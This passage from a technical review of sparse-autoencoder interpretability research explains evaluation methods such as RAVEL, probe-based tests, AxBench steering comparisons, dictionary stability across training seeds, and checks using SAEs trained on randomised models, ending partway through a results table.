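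Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what SAE errors contain by finding the linear map that best predicts an SAE's error from the original activation. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. For one SAE from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error were about the same size, they trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the unpredictable part left more variance unexplained (59% against 54%), and its latents were about 5 points less interpretable. Engels and colleagues suspect that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn. In the middle layers, this part stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0, so adding latents may never remove it.

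Adding either part of the SAE's error back to the reconstruction improved the language model's loss roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Size was therefore a fair guide to the damage done by these two parts of a single SAE's error, although it is a poor guide for comparing SAE errors with uniformly random ones.

### RAVEL: changing one fact about a city

Replacement tests a dictionary as a whole. RAVEL, one of the evaluations in SAEBench, tests whether some of its latents carry one fact and not another. A language model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". The goal is to change the first answer to "Japan" while the second stays "French":

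1. Run the model on a prompt about Paris and on one about Tokyo, and encode the activation at each city's name with the SAE.
2. Copy the values of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, and decode the result.
3. Put the edited activation into the run on Paris and let the model finish the sentence.

To select the latents, researchers train a mask on other cities, with the two aims of changing the country and preserving everything else. The cause score is the share of country prompts on which the answer switches to the second city's country. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. Their average is the disentanglement score:

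$$\text{disentanglement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{cause} + \text{isolation})$$

If 80% of the country answers switch and 70% of the others stay, the average score is 0.75. Copying every latent from Tokyo would change all the answers, giving a cause score near 1 and an isolation score near 0, while copying none would give the reverse. Both cases average about 0.5, so an average only slightly above 0.5 indicates little separation.

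A low isolation score can be caused by the model rather than a flaw in the dictionary. If the model's later layers compute a city's language from its country, changing the country will also change the language, even if the latents separate the two cleanly.

### SCR and TPP: damaging a probe

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. Researchers train a linear probe to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the probe can succeed by detecting gender. They then rank the latents by how much each one affects a separate probe for gender, set the top few to zero, and test the profession probe on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. The score is

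$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{\text{balanced} - \text{before}}$$

where "before" and "after" stand for the biased probe's accuracy before and after the ablation, and "balanced" stands for the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. If the ablation raises accuracy from 0.65 to 0.80 and the balanced probe reaches 0.95, the score is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. If the gender latents also carry information about professions, accuracy can fall and the score can be negative.

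Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several concepts and needs no biased classifier. Suppose there is one probe for each of three news topics: sport, business and science. Researchers ablate the latents most relevant to sport and measure the accuracy of all three probes, then do the same for business and science. With *A<sub>j</sub>* for the normal accuracy of probe *j* and *A<sub>i,j</sub>* for its accuracy after the ablation of topic *i*'s latents, the score is

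$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If the sport, business and science probes all start at an accuracy of 0.95, and ablating the sport latents lowers them to 0.60, 0.93 and 0.92 respectively, the targeted drop is 0.35 and the average side effect is 0.025. If ablating the latents for each of the other two topics gives the same targeted drop and average side effect, the score is the difference between them, 0.325. If an SAE's "sport" latents responded to news in general, ablating them would damage all three probes, and the SAE would score close to zero.

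In SAEBench, the probes for both tests read the same activation that the researchers edit, so the model's later layers do not affect the scores. A high score shows that the latents separate concepts within the activation, but not that the model uses them. The latent for French text in the opening example could score perfectly on TPP with probes for different languages. RAVEL is a stronger test in this respect because it measures the model's own answers.

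### Dictionaries built from known attributes

An SAE's score is hard to judge without knowing what a good dictionary would score. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built one for comparison in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used a task for which earlier researchers had traced the attention heads involved. Each sentence names two people, such as Mary and John, then says that John gave something to someone, but stops before naming the recipient. GPT-2 small completes it with the name that has appeared only once. Three attributes describe each sentence: the name to predict (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first.

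The supervised dictionary has one direction for each value of each attribute. To compute the direction for "the name to predict is Mary", Makelov and colleagues average an attention head's activation over all sentences where this is true and subtract the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\,a \mid \text{name to predict} = \text{Mary}\,] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus the three directions that apply to the sentence. Each direction always has the same strength, so this dictionary is less flexible than an SAE.

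The first of three tests measures approximation through the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one, which averages about 3.3. If replacing activations with reconstructions lowers it to 3.0, the reconstructions are 91% sufficient. The test also removes the reconstruction, leaving only the average and the error, to check whether the error still contains information the model can use. Ordinary L1 SAEs did well on both measures when trained on activations from this name-prediction task, but not when trained on general web text.

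The second test measures control. With the supervised dictionary, changing the name from John to Mary means subtracting *u*<sub>John</sub> and adding *u*<sub>Mary</sub>. For an SAE, a search picks the one latent to remove and the one to add that bring the activation closest to that of a sentence containing the other name. An edit counts as accurate if the model then predicts the same token as it does with the activation from that sentence.

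Accuracy alone would be misleading, because an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of the three attributes could replace nearly the whole activation by swapping one latent for another, without separating the attributes. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. On the two measures together, L1 SAEs were much worse than the supervised dictionary, but Gated and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with it. SAEs with random, untrained decoder directions did far worse than trained ones.

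The third test measures interpretability by how closely the sentences a latent fires on match a set that people can describe, such as the sentences where the name to predict is Mary. Many latents matched such a set with an F1 above 0.8, although Makelov and colleagues describe this part of the work as exploratory. The supervised directions score 1 by construction.

The results on control changed between versions of the paper. In the preprint, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) concluded that SAEs fell short of the supervised dictionary. They reported that SAEs tended to learn only the stronger of two relevant attributes, even when the difference was slight, and to split a two-valued attribute over many latents. Newer SAE designs did better, but under favourable conditions. The competitive SAEs were trained on sentences from this one template, and the TopK SAEs had exactly three active latents,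 one for each attribute. Researchers who train an SAE on general text do not know the right number of active latents. The SAEs trained on general text in this study, which all used the L1 design, did even worse at control.

### Locating a variable in an algorithm

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, test whether latents match the variables in a hypothesis about how a model solves a task. For two-digit addition, one hypothesis is that the model carries the one. In 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and in 30 + 47 it is 0. If certain latents hold the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such interventions after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

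Mueller and colleagues trained a mask over the latents of public SAEs to maximize this score, and did the same for principal components and for neurons. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the hypothesis to learn new directions for each variable. The table gives the average percentage over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first four columns cover multiple-choice science questions, where the variables are the letter of the answer and its position in the list.

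| | Letter, Gemma-2 2B | Position, Gemma-2 2B | Letter, Llama-3.1 8B | Position, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 84 (100) | 72 (83) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| SAE latents | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

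On the science questions, SAE latents did worse than neurons in every comparison. This is a serious result because SAEs are meant to provide better units than neurons. No method did well on the carry in Gemma, possibly because Gemma does not use a carry when it adds. A low score can therefore reflect a wrong hypothesis instead of bad latents, but that can't explain the SAEs' low scores on the science questions, since other methods succeeded there.

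*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using nonlinear functions improved substantially on the earlier ones in a later competition based on MIB. Some variables may not lie along fixed directions, although a more flexible method can also fit its training examples more easily.

### AxBench: detecting and steering

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to make its text express a concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering and concept detection on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts per layer from automated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, they collected 144 texts, half of which expressed it. The simplest baseline, difference-in-means, uses these to compute a direction:

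$$w = \text{mean activation with the concept} - \text{mean activation without it}$$

To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the steered model everyday instructions and had a language model rate each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. They chose the steering strength separately for each concept, using half of the instructions, and reported scores on the other half.

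These are the averages over both models:

| | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained on both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
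| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked far better than steering with a latent. The score for prompting rose with model size, from about 0.7 in Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 in Gemma-2-9B, while the SAE's score stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. Difference-in-means beat the SAE latent on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half.

The table also shows that detection performance is a poor guide to steering performance. Linear probes were among the worst at steering, although they were almost the best at detection. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to pick a better latent for each concept, the detection AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but the steering score fell slightly.

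The low scores are partly due to inaccurate descriptions of the latents. Steering with a wrongly described latent will not produce the described concept, even if the latent matches a real feature. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the automated descriptions tend to be about individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings.

### Choosing better latents for steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that earlier steering attempts used the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that detect something in the input from latents that promote something in the output, and they score each latent on both. Both scores use a list of the tokens the latent promotes most directly, which they get by multiplying its decoder direction by the matrix that turns activations into token logits. The input score is the fraction of the latent's top-activating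 tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how probable the highest-ranked token on the list becomes.

Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Latents in early layers generally had high input scores, and those in late layers had high output scores. A description based on the texts that activate a latent may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of steering with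 it.

On AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, Arad and colleagues raised the steering score by keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

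Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but in layer 31 about three quarters of the gain was present before they selected any latents. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain this earlier gain. The selected average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all concepts. The result shows that researchers can identify latents that steer well, but it doesn't show that an SAE has such a latent for most concepts.

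In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automated descriptions with human-written labels. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. For these latents, then, a close match with labelled text usually went with the expected effect on the model.

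The comparison with LoRA is uneven, however, because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's original concepts rather than the new labels. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that concepts such as "baseball" are easier to work into an answer. Like Arad and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the latents most likely to succeed.

Steering can also use several latents at once. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering. Latents whose directions are similar to a linear probe's tend to steer about equally well. A concept may therefore be split among these latents, and including more of them may improve steering.

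### Many latents at once, and activations that never occur

Steering with a group of latents may be more useful than steering with one, but it is weaker evidence about each latent. Any change to a 768-dimensional residual stream can be written as a combination of 768 independent directions, even random ones. An edit that alters hundreds of latents can therefore succeed even if none of them matches a feature. Makelov and colleagues limited their edits to two latents for this reason, whereas the masks in RAVEL and MIB can select many more.

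An intervention that has no effect is ambiguous too. If two latents carry the same information, setting either one to zero may change nothing because the other still supplies it. Networks also contain backup components. In the name-prediction task, some attention heads in GPT-2 small take over when others are disabled, so the effect of disabling a single head is smaller than its normal contribution.

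An intervention can also push the network into a state that no real input produces. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers follow the instructions less well with every method, and Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage". Later layers may use a latent very differently at several times its usual strength than they do on ordinary text.

Giving SAE latents normal strengths does not guarantee a normal activation. A real activation is surrounded by a plateau, a region in which small changes hardly affect GPT-2's output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no such plateaus around activations assembled from SAE latents, even when the latents matched some of the statistics and geometry of those in real activations. GPT-2 evidently responds to something in real activations that a plausible set of active latents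 leaves out.

Interchange interventions reduce this problem by copying values that the network computed on another input. The combination can still be new, since no real city is in Japan and has French as its main language. Ablating the "short" latent in the first-letter experiment was a smaller departure, because Chanin and colleagues used ordinary prompts and removed a contribution that was already present. The fall in the score for "S" is therefore fairly direct evidence that the model had been using that contribution.

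## Stability across training runs and duplication within a dictionary

Interventions test the latents of one trained SAE, but a second SAE trained on the same activations may have different latents. The network is the same in both training runs, so if an SAE's dictionary lists the network's features, retraining the SAE from different random starting weights should give the same list. If the lists differ, some entries depend on the starting weights, which are unrelated to the network. This check requires only a second training run, without labels, descriptions or known features.

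Song and colleagues measure the agreement by computing MCC, the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing, between two trained dictionaries rather than between a trained dictionary and the true one. A pairwise MCC of 1 means every direction in one dictionary has a partner in the other that is identical except possibly for its sign.

### How much two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

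For SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents were shared across training runs, compared with 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Unrelated directions would almost never count as shared, because in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given one typically has a similarity of only about 0.15.

Overlap rose with longer training, so some of the disagreement may come from stopping too early. It fell in wider dictionaries and in those with a larger number of active latents. Paulo and Belrose also warn that the SAEs in the first Gemma Scope collection all started from the same seed. Agreement between those SAEs is therefore weak evidence that their latents are reproducible.

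Song and colleagues reply that training can produce much more consistent dictionaries. They cite a theorem under which two TopK SAEs that reconstruct the data perfectly must have the same directions, up to order and scale. But the theorem assumes a very large set of examples. The set has 940,800 members for 16 latents with three active, and would have roughly 10<sup>200</sup> for 16,384 latents with 32 active. The theorem shows that consistency is possible in principle, but no real dataset comes close to meeting its condition.

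Song and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, with three runs per setting, and TopK reached a pairwise MCC of about 0.80. An average of 0.80 can include many poor matches, so this result conflicts less with the 42% figure than it seems to. In one comparison, about a sixth of the pairs had a similarity below 0.58. The SAEs were also half as wide as those behind the 42% figure, and the training settings were chosen to give each design its highest consistency.

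Rare latents were the least stable. The 33 most frequent latents had an average similarity of 0.96 with their partners, while the 127 rarest had 0.51. Partners with low similarity usually differed in meaning too. A language model rated how alike the partners' descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. Anyone searching for rare behaviour therefore relies on the latents most likely to change on retraining.

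The two groups disagree about which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues ranked TopK and BatchTopK highest. Choi, Lim and colleagues (*Beyond SAEs*, 2026) later compared the designs on four vision and language models and found almost no difference on average, with a pairwise MCC of 0.74 for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and 0.73 for TopK. The ranking therefore probably depends on the model and the training settings.

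### Training for stability

Restricting where the decoder directions can point can make dictionaries more consistent. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so they first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and use weighted averages of the cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each direction move a short distance from its average.

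They compared dictionaries of 2,000 directions for the vision model DINOv2. Stability here is essentially the pairwise MCC:

| | Stability | Explained variance | Highest similarity between two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.710 | 83.9% | 0.838 |
| TopK | 0.542 | 89.5% | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU | 0.539 | 89.9% | 0.560 |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 0.933 | 55.5% | 0.999 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% | 0.973 |

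The relaxed archetypal SAE is far more stable than TopK and explains only 0.2 percentage points less variance. Convex matrix factorisation, an older method, is equally stable but reconstructs poorly. The archetypal dictionary contains at least one pair of nearly identical directions, but the highest similarity between directions does not show how many such pairs there are.

Some of the stability may come from how the decoder is initialized. In Fel and colleagues' code, it starts at the cluster centres instead of random directions, so runs with the same centres begin with the same decoder. The directions are also concentrated in fewer dimensions than TopK's, which makes high similarity more likely by chance.

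A test with known objects gives separate evidence that the constraint helps. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, passed them through vision models, and measured how accurately the best latent for each object indicated whether that object was present. Accuracy was about 95% for the archetypal SAEs and 81% to 83% for TopK. The difference is larger than it looks because each collage contained only four of 9 to 20 possible objects, so always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time.

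Choi and colleagues keep the decoder free and replace the encoder with a search. For each input, their method, consistent sparse dictionary learning, runs 30 steps of an optimisation algorithm with an L1 penalty to find the best latent strengths. It then refits the strengths of the chosen latents without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage the penalty caused, before updating the decoder. An extra penalty discourages latents that fire on the same input from having similar directions.

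Across 36 combinations of model, width and sparsity, the average pairwise MCC was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for Matching Pursuit, the next best. The activations of matched latents had a correlation of 0.78, against 0.49 for Matching Pursuit and 0.69 for TopK. Reconstruction was about as good as in ordinary SAEs. The main drawback is speed, since training took 8 to 10 times as long as for TopK and encoding new activations took about 20 times as long. Choi and colleagues tested only small models and do not know whether the gain would hold for models with billions of parameters.

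Shrinkage affected stability in one of the two models examined more closely. On Pythia-160M, adding the refitting step to the per-input search raised the pairwise MCC from 0.29 to 0.84 and the explained variance from 69% to 92%. Without refitting, the method needed a heavier L1 penalty to reach the same sparsity, and most of its latents died. On the vision model CLIP, refitting hardly changed the pairwise MCC.

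Methods like these choose among dictionaries that reconstruct almost equally well, so the result depends on whether their added assumptions are true. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, show this with synthetic data that imitates images and captions. They added a small penalty that encourages a latent to respond equally to an image and its caption. The penalty raised the match between learned and true activations from 0.29 to 0.52 when the shared features behaved this way, and made no difference when they did not. Explained variance was at least 99% in every case and could not have shown which dictionary was better.

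### Whether there is a correct dictionary size

Even perfect agreement between runs would not show how many latents the dictionary should have. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether SAEs of any size find canonical units, which they define as a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken into smaller ones.

Stitching tests completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Suppose a feature has strength 5 on some input. If the smaller SAE has no latent for it, adding one from the larger SAE can lower the squared error from 25 to 0. If the smaller SAE already represents the feature, adding the latent makes the reconstruction include it twice, which raises the error from 0 to 25, so the new latent has to replace the old one.

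Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on a layer of GPT-2 small. Adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one usually lowered the reconstruction error if its decoder direction had a similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. The smaller SAE had therefore missed some information altogether, rather than representing it more coarsely. Adding more similar latents usually raised the error, so the researchers swapped these in for their counterparts in the smaller SAE. They added and swapped latents in stages to move from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288, and both operations lowered the error on average.

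Larger dictionaries also combine features. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The larger dictionary is sparser but has no latent for "blue" alone. This can happen even when colour and shape are independent, so it does not require the parent-child relationship behind absorption.

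Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE takes each direction as input and approximates it by combining a few more basic directions. It decomposed the direction of an "Einstein" latent into parts whose descriptions included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of these parts resembled latents in smaller SAEs, as expected if larger SAEs combine the latents of smaller ones.

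This shows that the directions have a shared structure, but not that the network builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. A network could have a separate Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with "scientist" because the two have similar effects on later layers. The meta-SAE is also an SAE, so it may learn convenient combinations for the same reasons as the first SAE. Testing whether the network uses the parts separately would require an intervention.

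A more stable method does not determine which dictionary size is right. When Choi and colleagues applied their method to CLIP, one latent in a dictionary of 3,072 responded to golden retrievers, while six related latents in a dictionary of 12,288 responded to details such as fur, tails and muzzles. Across the four models, about half of the reproducible latents in the smaller dictionaries had at least two counterparts in the larger ones. The smaller and larger dictionaries could both be accurate, at different levels of detail.

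Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose a more general rule in *Interpretability as Compression*: among dictionaries that reconstruct equally well, prefer the one that gives the shortest description of the activations. In a simple version, each active latent costs log₂ *M* bits to identify among *M* latents and another *B* bits to record its strength:

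$$\text{description length} \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 M)$$

With 16,384 latents, an L0 of 50 and 8 bits per strength, the description takes 50 × (8 + 14) = 1,100 bits. A dictionary with about a million latents and an L0 of 45 takes 45 × (8 + 20) = 1,260 bits. The larger dictionary is sparser, but its description is longer because identifying each active latent takes 20 bits instead of 14. It would need an L0 below 40 to have the shorter description.

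The rule therefore limits the reward for splitting features more finely. On images of handwritten digits, it favoured latents for line segments over latents for whole digits or tiny fragments. But the size it selects depends on how much error is tolerated and how precisely activation strengths are recorded. A short description also may not be the one the network uses, so the rule offers a principled way to choose a size but doesn't test whether the latents are right.

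### Duplicate latents

A dictionary can also contain nearly the same direction several times. Zhang and Wang measure this by the cosine similarity between decoder directions, so two latents can count as duplicates even if they never fire together. For example, one latent might fire on "the" and another on "a", but both write almost the same direction. Someone reading the texts that activate them would count two features, even though activating either one artificially would have almost the same effect.

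Duplicates make it harder to tell which concepts matter. If two latents each carry half of a concept that contributes 6 units to an output on average, both rank below a latent that contributes 4. Zhang and Wang found that duplication is more common among dominant latents, which makes the problem worse. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input.

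Duplicates can also make a dictionary look more stable. If five of its ten latents reappear exactly in a second run and the other five have partners with a similarity of only 0.2, the pairwise MCC is 0.6. If both runs replace three of their unreliable latents with copies of the same reliable one, the MCC rises to 0.84, even though neither dictionary has gained a new reproducible feature.

Choi and colleagues saw this effect when they removed the similarity penalty from their method. On CLIP, the pairwise MCC was 0.85 without the penalty and 0.78 with it. But the version without the penalty had about 5,600 duplicates among 12,288 latents, while the full method had about one. When they removed near-duplicates from the version without the penalty, its score also fell to 0.78. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, therefore recommends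 reporting the duplication rate and the share of dead latents together with stability across seeds.

OrtSAE, which Korznikov and colleagues proposed in 2025, penalises similar decoder directions whether or not the latents fire together. In the earlier example, the absorbing latent (*p* + *c*)/√2 has a similarity of 0.71 with the parent *p*, so this penalty discourages it. Korznikov and colleagues found less absorption in OrtSAE than in ordinary SAEs. The penalty used by Choi and colleagues would not affect this pair, because the parent's latent doesn't fire when the absorbing one does.

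OrtSAE's broader penalty carries a different risk. A network may represent related features, such as two breeds of dog, with similar directions. Pushing the latents for those features apart would make them less accurate, and the error would not show up in the duplication rate.

### Stable errors and unstable discoveries

Some methods are reproducible but still give the wrong directions. Principal component analysis normally returns the same directions when rerun on the same data, but these directions are always perpendicular, so they cannot match features in superposition.

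Separate SAE training runs can also make the same mistake, because absorption lowers the training loss and so pushes every run toward the same absorbing dictionary. If two runs both learn {*p*, (*p* + *c*)/√2}, their pairwise MCC is 1, but their MCC with the true features {*p*, *c*} is only (1 + 0.71)/2, or about 0.85. Song and colleagues found that pairwise MCC was a practical lower bound on the recovery of true features in their synthetic experiments, but this example shows that the bound can fail.

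Choi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between stability, measured by pairwise MCC, and recovery of the true directions across 16 synthetic settings and several SAE designs. However, the settings ranged from easy to very hard, and difficulty lowers both scores, so the correlation does not show that the more stable of two SAEs trained on the same data is better. The synthetic features also fired independently, which rules out the parent-child pairs that produce absorption. In a language model, low stability is therefore stronger evidence of poor recovery than high stability is of good recovery.

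Stability can be low even when the latents are correct. If a network has 1,000 equally useful features and each SAE has room for a random 500, two runs will share only about half of their latents, even if every latent is correct. Stability can also be low when an SAE has more latents than there are true features. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 true features, the match with the true features was 0.95, but the pairwise MCC was only 0.77, because each run found the features but filled its spare latents differently.

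Repeated runs on Pythia-160M give some idea of how much random selection contributes to the differences between runs. Between two runs, 58% of latents had no partner. If every latent had the same 58% chance of lacking a partner in each new run, only about 1% would still lack one after eight comparisons (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). But when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Evidently some latents turn up in nearly every run, while others hardly ever recur. The rare ones may come from a very large pool of real features, or they may be accidents of training.

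Latents that appeared in more runs had higher detection scores on average, but some that appeared in only one run had convincing descriptions. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in another run had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. A researcher would have missed the Supreme Court latent by keeping only reproducible latents or by training only the second SAE.

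## Do the metrics measure what they claim to?

The latent for Supreme Court citations had a good detection score, but it appeared in only one of nine training runs. It may have been a rare discovery, or the detection test may have been too easy to pass. To find out, researchers have to test the metric itself. They can apply it to something that should score badly, such as an SAE trained on the activations of an untrained network, and see whether the score drops. They can also check that the metric gives the same result when repeated, and that it tracks the right answer when the answer is known.

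### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after randomising the models' weights in three ways. First, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. Third, they used the models' published weights from before the first training step. As a control, they ran the trained models but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

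For 100 latents from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions and took the fuzzing test. In many settings the scores for random and trained models were similar, while the noise control scored far lower. Explained variance followed much the same pattern. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change this, nor did varying the dictionary size and L0 on one of the models. (Loss recovered is no help here, because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.)

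Many of the latents from random models really are easy to describe. One in layer 24 of a random 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on the token "vegetables" and nothing else, and its description scored an AUC of 0.96. Such latents exist because a token enters the model as the same vector every time, and random layers transform that vector without erasing it. If the embeddings are already sparse sums of features, *x* = *Dz* with most entries of *z* equal to zero, then multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

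$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse code *z* is the same, so an SAE can still recover it. Random layers may also create new sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured noise through a small random network, SAEs could represent the outputs almost as sparsely as outputs from structured inputs. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

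A simple additional measurement, the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, did separate trained from random models. Entropy is zero if the latent fires on a single token and grows as its activation spreads over more. In trained models, it rose in later layers, while in random models it usually stayed low. Some latents in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had both high entropy and good descriptions, meaning that they fired on many different tokens with something in common. In random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions. Bricken and colleagues noticed a similar difference in 2023. They could make little sense of the latents from a random one-layer model, except for those that responded to a single token.

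The experiment by Heap and colleagues shows that a high average description score is not evidence of learned computation, because latents that merely identify a token can produce one. It does not show that SAEs learn nothing about trained models, and they do not claim that it does. The average is also a weak measure of the SAE's quality. For Pythia-1B, they trained an SAE with only twice as many latents as activation dimensions and four latents active at a time. It explained much less variance than their standard SAEs, but its latents scored about as well.

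Some scores were too high even as measures of the descriptions. One latent from a random model fires on the letters "cou" in "couple" and in the French word "Parcourez". Llama described it as "Polite expressions of gratitude", and the description scored 0.946. The judge could hardly have relied on that description, so it presumably used a shortcut like those in the tests stored on Neuronpedia. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, tested four scoring methods with two language models and found that decisions about how to run the scoring dominated the variation in scores. Comparing description scores from different papers is therefore unsafe.

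### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines in which the language model is trained but part of the SAE is random. An SAE that is prevented from learning the model's features should score badly on any metric that measures how well it has learned them.

The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, so the SAE can learn only when to use each one. The frozen encoder has fixed random directions, so the SAE can learn thresholds and decoder directions but not which direction in the activation each latent responds to. The soft-frozen decoder also starts from random directions, but training can change them as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. After each training step, the procedure pulls back any direction that has moved further.

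They trained all of these on the same data as an ordinary SAE. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| | Explained variance | Probing, *k* = 1 | Probing, *k* = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
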